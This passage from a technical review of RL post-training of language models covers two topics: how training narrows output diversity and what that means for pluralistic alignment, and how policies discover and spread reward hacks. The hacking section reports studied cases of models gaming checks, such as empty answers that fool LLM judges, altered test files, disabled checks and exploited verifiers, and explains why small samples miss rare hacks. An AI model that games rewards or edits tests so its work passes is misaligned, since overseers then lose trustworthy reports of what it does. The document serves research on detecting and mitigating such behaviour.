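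The targets differ in more than noise, because the group's success rate doesn't show which responses were right. The reward also penalizes the absolute gap between confidence and target, which favours extreme claims when the target is 1 or 0. For an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.30 for claiming certainty and 0.42 for stating 70 percent. With the group's success rate as the target, stating 70 percent is close to the best choice. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of lower variance on calibration from the effect of rewarding the model for stating a different number.

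## What narrowing means for pluralistic alignment

Many questions people ask a chat model are about values and have no right answer to measure calibration against. A model that answers them the same way every time may leave out views that many of its users hold. Pluralistic alignment is the effort to build AI systems that can represent or serve people who reasonably hold different values. Whether a loss of output diversity hinders this effort depends on how the system is supposed to handle disagreement.

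### Three aims

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50 percent of residents want a broad expansion, 30 percent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 percent want no change.

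| Aim | What the model should do | Does it need varied samples? |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Present all three positions in one answer | No |
| Steerable pluralism | Answer from a requested view, such as putting access for people with limited mobility first | No, but the answer must change with the request |
| Distributional pluralism | Take the three positions 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time | Yes, unless the residents agree |

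(The Overton window is a term from politics for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.)

A model can fully meet the Overton aim with almost no diversity across samples, by giving the same three-sided answer every time. Diversity also doesn't guarantee the distributional aim, because a model can produce many different answers that no resident supports. A model can even match the city as a whole while misrepresenting every group in it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two equally large groups support an option at rates of 80 and 20 percent, and the model swaps the two rates, which leaves overall support at 50 percent.

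Sorensen and colleagues found that post-training usually moves models away from the distributional aim. They compared models' answers to international opinion surveys with people's answers, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For American respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. Part of the base models' advantage may come from uncertainty, since a model that spreads its probability widely because it can't parse the question can still match a divided public's answers more closely than a model that concentrates its probability on one answer.

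The same training can help the Overton aim. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, sampled five answers to each of 434 controversial questions from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version. Word overlap between answers to the same question was 0.36 for the chat model and 0.17 for the base model, though the chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long, which may account for some of the difference. The chat model also took the same stance more consistently. But far more of its answers presented both sides, whereas most of the base model's answers said yes or no. Reinforcement learning can also target this aim directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives.

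Olmo 3's large fall in embedding distance on contested questions shows that the model's sampled answers became more alike, but each answer may still contain as many views as before.

### Training a model towards one side

A narrow default seems to threaten the steerable aim least, because a user can ask for another view. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether a model can still give another view on request after one-sided training. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers at opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which reflects attitudes to uncertainty.

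For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, which makes 12 runs per setup. They then measured three things on new questions. The default is the share of questions on which the model favours the trained side when the prompt names no view. Steerability is the share on which it follows instructions to answer from either side. Recognition is the share on which it correctly identifies which answer matches a description of each side.

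The table shows averages for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The last column gives the averages after Dierking and colleagues applied a repair to the fine-tuned models.

| Measure | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

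The starting default has to be 50 percent because the average covers runs in both directions. The results were almost the same on questions about work and family, two subjects that Dierking and colleagues had left out of training.

Steerability fell much less when the models answered in their own words. A language-model judge rated how well these answers followed an instruction to take the untrained side, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement. The average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The fine-tuned models could still argue for a view even though they almost never chose the matching option when given two.

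Dierking and colleagues used the recognition test to find out whether models fail to follow an instruction because they can't identify the requested view or because they refuse to adopt it. Most steering failures came with recognition failures, so refusal seems to explain only a small share. When they trained the finished models only on recognition questions, steerability returned, which also suggests that recognition was the main problem. The default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it.

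The link between recognition and steerability is less clear in a second dataset of survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. Fine-tuning towards one group raised recognition from 13 to 33 percent but lowered steerability from 46 to 31 percent. Training on recognition questions again improved both, to 64 and 66 percent. Since the recognition and steering prompts are worded almost identically, some of the improvement may come from practice on a similar task.

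The repair was also incomplete. In one of the 12 runs on cultural values, the default fell to 35 percent, so the model no longer favoured the trained side. In another, only 21 percent of the free-text answers were usable.

### Concentration without sampled responses

Dierking and colleagues also trained the Llama model with RLHF, and one detail of their method bears directly on the role of gradient variance. Each question had only two permitted answers, A and B, so instead of sampling responses they could calculate the objective exactly:

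$$\pi(A)\,r(A)+\pi(B)\,r(B)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The rewards came from a reward model and stayed fixed throughout training. If $p$ is the probability of A and $u$ is its log-odds, the gradient with respect to $u$ is

$$p(1-p)\,\big[r(A)-r(B)-\beta\,(u-u_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

with no sampling of responses at all. The policies still moved towards the trained side. (The paper defines $\beta$ the other way up, so the table converts its values to the weight on the KL penalty.)

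| KL weight $\beta$ | Default on the trained side | Average free-text position (4 is neutral, 7 is the trained end) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 4.42 |
| 0.02 | 90% | 5.50 |
| 0.001 | 92% | 6.16 |

The formula explains why a weaker penalty had this effect. In a typical case, the reward model scored the trained answer 0.42 higher than the other. At $\beta=0.2$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds in favor of the trained answer by about 8, which may not be enough to overturn a strong initial preference. At $\beta=0.02$, it multiplies them by more than a billion.

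Concentration can therefore occur without noise from sampled responses. Random drift and early commitment to a lucky sample cannot explain this result, because both depend on which responses the policy happens to draw.

Variance could still matter despite this result. Every RLHF run used the exact calculation, so there was no noisier run for comparison. The reward also favoured one side on almost every question, whereas drift matters most when two responses are equally good. Some gradient noise also remained, because each update used a single question and the order of the questions was random.

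The default percentage is also a rough measure of concentration. It counts the questions on which the trained answer is more likely, so a model that favored that answer 51–49 on every question would score 100 percent. It compares only the probabilities of the two answer letters, which together often had less than half of the model's next-token probability after RLHF. The free-text ratings don't have that problem, and they show the same shift.

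Steerability on the multiple-choice questions fell during RLHF at every KL weight, and faster when the penalty was weaker. Dierking and colleagues found a similar pattern with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, where steerability stayed above 80 percent at $\beta=2$ but fell below 25 percent at $\beta=0.05$. The model's default answers moved almost completely to the trained side at both settings. With free-text answers after RLHF, however, steerability fell more under the stronger penalty. The average dropped from 6.28 to 4.31 with a KL weight of 0.1, but only to 5.38 with a weight of 0.001. A stronger KL penalty therefore doesn't reliably keep a model steerable.

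### Stance-distribution matching

If the reward causes the concentration, developers can change what they reward. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty to the usual objective:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Here $p$ is how often the policy's responses express each view, $q$ is the mix of views the developer wants, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new penalty. The developer chooses $q$ separately from the reward, whereas preference matching takes its target from the reward model.

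If $p_0$ is the mix of views under the ordinary optimal policy, the new optimum is

$$p^*(s)\propto p_0(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\;q(s)^{\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)}$$

for each view $s$. Within a view, the relative probabilities of the responses stay the same. In the earlier example of a 60–40 preference for A over B with a neutral reference model, the ordinary optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ expresses A 98 percent of the time. With an even target, the figure falls to 88 percent at $\lambda=0.1$ and 59 percent at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=1$, it cannot exceed 60 percent however weak the KL penalty becomes.

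The practical version, stance-distribution matching, relies on language-model judges. One judge identifies the prompts that involve the chosen value dimension. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and a judge places the responses to the relevant prompts on a seven-point scale from one end of that dimension to the other. A response at point $s$ then receives a bonus of $\log q(s)-\log\hat p(s)$, where $q$ is the target distribution and $\hat p$ is a running estimate of how often the policy has recently taken each position. If the target for a position is 25 percent, the bonus is 1.6 when the policy has been taking that position 5 percent of the time and −0.7 when it has been taking it 50 percent of the time.

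Dierking and colleagues tested this in two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In each run, they rewarded one end of one dimension and set a target mix for another.

| Rewarded end | Default on the rewarded end | Dimension with a target | KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and achievement | 43% → 97% | Attitude to hierarchy | 0.58 → 0.24 |
| Indulgence | 82% → 91% | Individualism or collectivism | 1.12 → 0.67 |

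Both runs became one-sided where the reward was one-sided, and moved closer to the target where there was a target. The updates shared several techniques with GRPO, including group normalization, ratio clipping and the K3 estimate of the KL penalty. These techniques evidently don't prevent a model from expressing a wider mix of views when the reward favors it.

The method matches the target across all relevant prompts combined, not on each one. A policy could therefore answer every question one-sidedly, with no variety between samples, as long as it favoured different sides on different questions. Dierking and colleagues argue that matching across prompts is the more natural goal because users care about views appearing in the right proportions across the model's answers. Their experiments used the same judge model to supply the training signal and measure the result, and did not test whether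 the trained models remained steerable.

### Disagreement among people

Gradient noise and human disagreement can both look like inconsistency in the training signal, but more data reduces only the noise. Drawing more responses reduces gradient noise, as does using a better baseline. If 60 percent of people prefer one answer, collecting another million votes will measure the 60–40 split more precisely but not remove it. A reward model that pools everyone's votes still gives each response one score, and a zero-variance gradient would only optimize that score more accurately.

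In further RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues simulated disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25 percent of the training questions. The reward models still ranked the majority view higher on at least 83 percent of new questions in every dimension. At the weakest KL penalty, the policy's default favoured the majority view on 93 percent of questions, about the same as with unanimous labels. The figure fell to 70 percent with a 55–45 split.

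Pooling can also hide how strongly people feel. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention them less. Suppose 80 percent of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grants and the other 20 percent gain 20 units. Mentioning the grants has an average benefit of 3.2 units but loses 80 percent of the comparisons.

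When annotators compare all pairs equally often, a standard reward model provably ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here means each response's average chance of winning a comparison. There is also a proof that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison does not record how much the outcome matters to the annotator.

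Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores. In one version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $\sigma$ marks a response that people judge differently, and it should stay large however much data the developers collect.

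Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue data, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They did not tell the model which criterion each annotator used. The responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict.

They then ranked responses by a score near the bottom of each one's predicted range, which penalizes responses that some annotators would score badly. When another version of the method ranked responses this way, the share of jailbreak prompts (attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers) on which the harmful response ranked higher fell from 32 to 13 percent. The share for a standard reward model was 25 percent. This caution is useful for safety, but on questions of values it would work against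 pluralism by penalizing any view that part of the population dislikes. Ranking by $\mu$ alone would again ignore the disagreement. The developer still has to decide how to handle the disagreement that the method finds.

Another approach is to train several reward models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes personalized reward models as a way to achieve steerable pluralism. MaxMin-RLHF trains reward models for different groups and improves the result for the worst-served group. But a method that accounts for diverse preferences can still select one answer for everybody, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out.

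Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep several reward models separate and give each a weight. For any two responses, they aim for the total weight of the models preferring one to match the share of people who prefer it. If people split 60–40 between two responses, a single reward model can prefer only one, so its squared error is at least $0.4^2=0.16$. Two models with opposite preferences, weighted 0.6 and 0.4 to match the split, reduce the error for that pair to zero.

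The method adds one model at a time, training each on the error that remains, and it needs only the vote shares, not the annotators' identities. On four datasets, between two and four models were enough to beat the best possible single ranking. Developers could train a policy on each reward model and use the set for any of the three aims. They could show all the policies' answers together, choose the policy that fits a user, or pick a policy at random according to its weight. Halpern and colleagues did not train these policies, so we don't know how varied their outputs would be.

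Vote shares also don't show which opinions go together. If half of the annotators prefer formal answers and half prefer short ones, the votes don't show whether these are the same people. Many different sets of reward models fit the same votes, and the chosen set may represent viewpoints that no real group holds.

### The case for a narrow default

Variety between samples is sometimes a fault. Sorensen and colleagues give customer support as a case where a model should not reproduce a population's spread of answers. If a company's assistant describes the refund policy differently one time in ten, some customers will act on the wrong description. Consistency also matters for questions of judgment, because two people with the same problem may reasonably object if chance decides which advice each gets.

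Matching a population exactly also carries a safety risk, because the model will express harmful opinions as often as people hold them unless developers first exclude the unacceptable ones. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer on highly contested issues than trying to mirror the public, although they add that a seemingly neutral answer can contain a hidden bias.

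Random variety may not even help the individual user. If half of a model's answers favor car-free streets, someone who asks once sees one position and can't tell that the next person might see another. Explaining all three positions every time would tell that user more.

These arguments support giving a model a narrow default, but not removing its ability to give other answers. Dierking and colleagues describe a good default as a starting point that context can override, as when an assistant usually suggests recipes with animal products but stops once it learns that the user is vegan. After their recognition training, the repaired models mostly kept their default and could again take either side when told to, which suggests that having a narrow default and being able to depart from it are largely separable. But those instructions described the requested view explicitly. Most users don't state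 their values before asking a question, so a model with a narrow default also has to work out from the conversation when that default is wrong for the user.

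## What narrowing means for finding reward hacks

Every training reward is an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and a policy that tries few kinds of response exposes few of the reward's flaws. A policy learns a reward hack when it happens to produce one during training and the reward reinforces it. Developers can then notice the hack in the policy's outputs or in the training record. Less exploration makes the policy less likely to discover a hack, but it can also make the reward look sounder to developers than it is. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) reports that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways.

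### How a policy discovers a hack

Online training can reinforce a hack only if the policy samples it and the reward function accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines exposure as the expected number of rewarded hacks per training step. If 2 percent of responses contain a hack and the judge accepts it 60 percent of the time, a step with 256 responses has an exposure of about 3.

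Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO, using other language models to judge its answers. These judges sometimes mark an empty answer, such as the words "Thought process:", as correct. Before this training, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses, about one in 9,200, fell into any of the 14 families of empty answers that the researchers looked for.

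They therefore mixed the patterns into fine-tuning data at different rates before starting reinforcement learning. The policy later exploited the judge in 12 of the 33 main runs with seeded patterns. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure was the first to increase sharply. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was first in only six.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows how rarity affects timing. The company had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word, which was different in each run.

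| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (48% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays a hack but does not make it safe. But even "Tuesday" appeared in about one in 640 stories, and since all the shares match multiples of 1/640, that figure may come from a single story. Much rarer hacks may never become common in a run of ordinary length. In a control run without seeding, Lyu and colleagues' policy produced only five empty answers in 76,800 responses and had not begun to exploit the judge after 300 steps.

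Suppose that in the three-armed bandit example of Chung and colleagues, the reward of 1 is a scoring error and the reward of 0.7 belongs to an honest answer. The low baseline left some runs stuck on the 0.7 arm, so those runs would have avoided the hack that every run with the higher baseline would have found. Early commitment is still a poor safeguard, because it would block genuine improvements just as often.

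Sampling more responses has the opposite effect. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs on programming problems with a loophole. In most runs, the loophole let the model write the function that tested its own code. Raising the number of responses per prompt from 16 to as many as 64 could make hacking dominant earlier. A hack that occurs in 1 in 1,000 responses has a 23 percent chance of appearing in a batch of 256 and a 64 percent chance in a batch of 1,024. Larger batches also reduce gradient noise, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of lower variance from that of more chances to find the hack.

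### How one hack takes over

Once a model has discovered a reward hack, narrowing favours the hack. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), fine-tuning had already taught a model to hack a flawed verifier in 56.2 percent of its test answers. GRPO raised that share to 97.8 percent with only 320 training responses per run, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, which would have looked like excellent progress to anyone watching only the reward. The pattern was the same across all five random seeds.

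A shared baseline can speed up the takeover because, as *STAR-GRPO* (2026) points out, a hacked reward also changes the advantages of the other responses in its group. Suppose three honest responses score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The best is above the average of 0.5, so training would make it more likely. If a fourth response scores 1 through a hack, the average rises to 0.625, which is above all three honest scores, so training would make all three less likely.

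Prime Intellect found that the variance of the hidden reward within a group peaked within two steps of when hacking began to increase rapidly, then fell back to zero as nearly every response contained the rewarded word. Low reward variance late in a run can therefore be a sign that nearly all responses already use a hack.

The policy may also settle on one hack among several. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to reach a target number. A model could cheat by changing the target in one file or disabling the check in the test file. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated in 96.3 percent of its answers under greedy decoding, always by altering the test file. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning alone cheated in 60.7 percent, always by changing the target.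 The paper describes the larger model's behaviour as a form of mode collapse around the hacking strategy.

The first hack to dominate does not always remain dominant. In four of their runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded two patterns, a common one and a rarer one that the judge accepted more often. The common pattern dominated first in all four runs, but in three of them the rarer one had replaced it by step 300. In the fourth, the rarer pattern had disappeared from the policy's outputs, so the common one remained. Narrowing can therefore leave a less effective hack in place by eliminating a better one.

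### Experiments on exploration and the estimator

No published study appears to vary gradient variance alone and count reward hacks. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, where they compared three algorithms under a deliberately bad reward. They gave vision-language models 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else, then had another model judge how many of the trained models' responses were hacks.

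| Algorithm | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% |

For GRPO and RLOO, the table gives the range across model sizes. Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO was less prone to the hack because dividing by the group's standard deviation dilutes extreme rewards. If one response in a group of eight contains the phrase, its advantage is 6 under RLOO but about 2.6 under GRPO. RLOO may therefore have taken larger steps towards the hack. DAPO also divides by the standard deviation, yet at the smallest model size it produced the hack as often as RLOO, so the division cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers did not measure gradient variance.

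In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues reduced reward hacking by penalizing large gradients. Their method steers training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate. It targets the size of the gradient rather than how much the gradient varies between samples.

There is also little direct evidence on how entropy relates to the time a policy takes to discover a reward hack. Raising the sampling temperature makes a policy try more varied responses, but it does not reliably prevent collapse under a poor reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested a reward based on the model's own token-level entropy, with no check on whether its answers were correct. Runs at temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 all collapsed to short responses. Changing the number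 of responses per prompt changed how the runs failed.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyses training that rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. If the algorithm samples and computes probabilities at the same temperature, the temperature affects how fast the policy collapses but not where it ends up. In one example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 cut the time to near-total concentration from 950 steps to 100. An entropy bonus could help, but only at a limited range of strengths.

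### What a sample can reveal

Developers usually look for hacks by reading or automatically checking a sample of responses. If each response has an independent probability $q$ of containing a particular hack, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ responses is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

| Rate of the hack | 100 responses | 1,000 responses | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
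| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A hack that appears in most of the policy's outputs will show up in the first few responses. But a rare hack can be missed even in a large sample, because 1,000 clean responses only rule out rates above about 3 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a widely used system could produce thousands of hacked responses a day.

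A sample with no hacks is even weaker evidence about the reward when it comes from a narrow policy. Suppose training concentrates the policy on honest answers and the rate of a hack falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 answers would then miss the hack 99 percent of the time. The hack would still earn the maximum reward, so another policy trained on the same reward might learn it.

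Khalifa and colleagues' results show how much the starting policy matters. When they trained eight models directly on the puzzle, only two learned to cheat. The 7-billion-parameter model was one of the six that did not. In a separate experiment, they first fine-tuned that model on solutions from a stronger model, 1.2 percent of which happened to contain cheating. After reinforcement learning, it cheated 96.3 percent of the time. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* similarly reports that it was unexpectedly hard to get models to hack through reinforcement learning, even in an environment built with 26 types of exploit. A model may therefore not cheat during training even when the environment has many loopholes.

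Even a policy that hacks constantly may reveal only one flaw. When Khalifa and colleagues sampled the 7-billion-parameter model at a temperature of 1, it changed the target in about 1 in 2,900 responses, so a sample of 1,000 would have only a 29 percent chance of including an example. Fixing the visible hack may just lead to another. Lyu and colleagues twice repeated a run with the winning pattern blocked, and a different pattern took over, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

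Varied prompts help because hacks often depend on the prompt. Suppose a policy always hacks on 1 prompt in 100 and never on the others. Sampling 100 responses to each of ten prompts would find the hack about 10 percent of the time, whereas one response to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find it. The prompts should include difficult ones, because in Lyu and colleagues' main runs, exploitation occurred only in training on hard problems, where a hack was often the only response in its group to earn a reward.

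Several training runs help for a similar reason. On hard problems in that study, the policy exploited one of the judges in only one of three runs. If each new run had a one-in-three chance of exposing the flaw, five runs would expose it 87 percent of the time. The three runs started from policies that produced the seeded patterns at different rates, so varying the starting policy may be as important as varying the random seed. Timing also varies between runs of the same recipe. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the median onset in five runs differed from the median in another five by 24 percent on average.

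Comparing outputs across training can reveal changes that individual responses do not show. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias, such as a preference for self-praise, in a language-model judge. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six settings and did not appear in two others. An AI agent that compared outputs from different stages of training located the onset to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases.

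Implausibly high scores are another clue. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), a language model searched for better cloud-scheduling programs. Genuine solutions reached about 0.01, while programs that used the evaluator to pick their answers typically exceeded 0.015. The researchers noticed the hack by reading the programs, then used the score to filter out other programs that cheated.

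### Hacks created by chance labels

Errors in a learned reward can cause similar trouble without a planted loophole. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized policies against the smaller models, the large model's scores for those policies rose and then fell, a pattern known as reward-model overoptimization.

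Under offline methods such as DPO, the policy cannot find a loophole by chance during training, but the preference data can still cause reward hacking. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, traced two kinds of offline reward hacking to labels decided by chance on responses that are rare in the data. In Type I, a poor response wins a comparison by luck, and training makes it too likely. In Type II, a good response loses by luck, and training makes it less likely, even if the starting model correctly gave it a high probability.

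Under the standard preference model, a response whose true reward is one point lower than its competitor's wins 27 percent of the time. If it wins the only comparison it appears in, nothing in the data corrects the mistake. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that, in some problems with just three responses, DPO and several related methods have at least a 10 percent chance of each type of failure, Type I and Type II, however large the dataset. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss in reward is more than 0.15 for Type I and more than 0.1 for Type II. Keeping the policy close to the reference model doesn't prevent either failure. The proofs use constructed cases, so they don't show how often these failures happen in practice.

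Reducing this kind of noise directly reduces hacking. If nine people label the pair instead of one and the majority decides, the chance that the label favors the worse response falls from 27 to about 7 percent. Reducing gradient variance would not have the same benefit, because the model would just fit the mistaken label more closely.

When extra labels are too expensive, training can give less influence to existing labels that are doubtful. Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER-DL, estimates reward more cautiously and updates labels during training so that untrustworthy pairs gradually stop affecting the policy. It beat DPO by up to 13.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, but these benchmarks measure response quality and don't count hacks.
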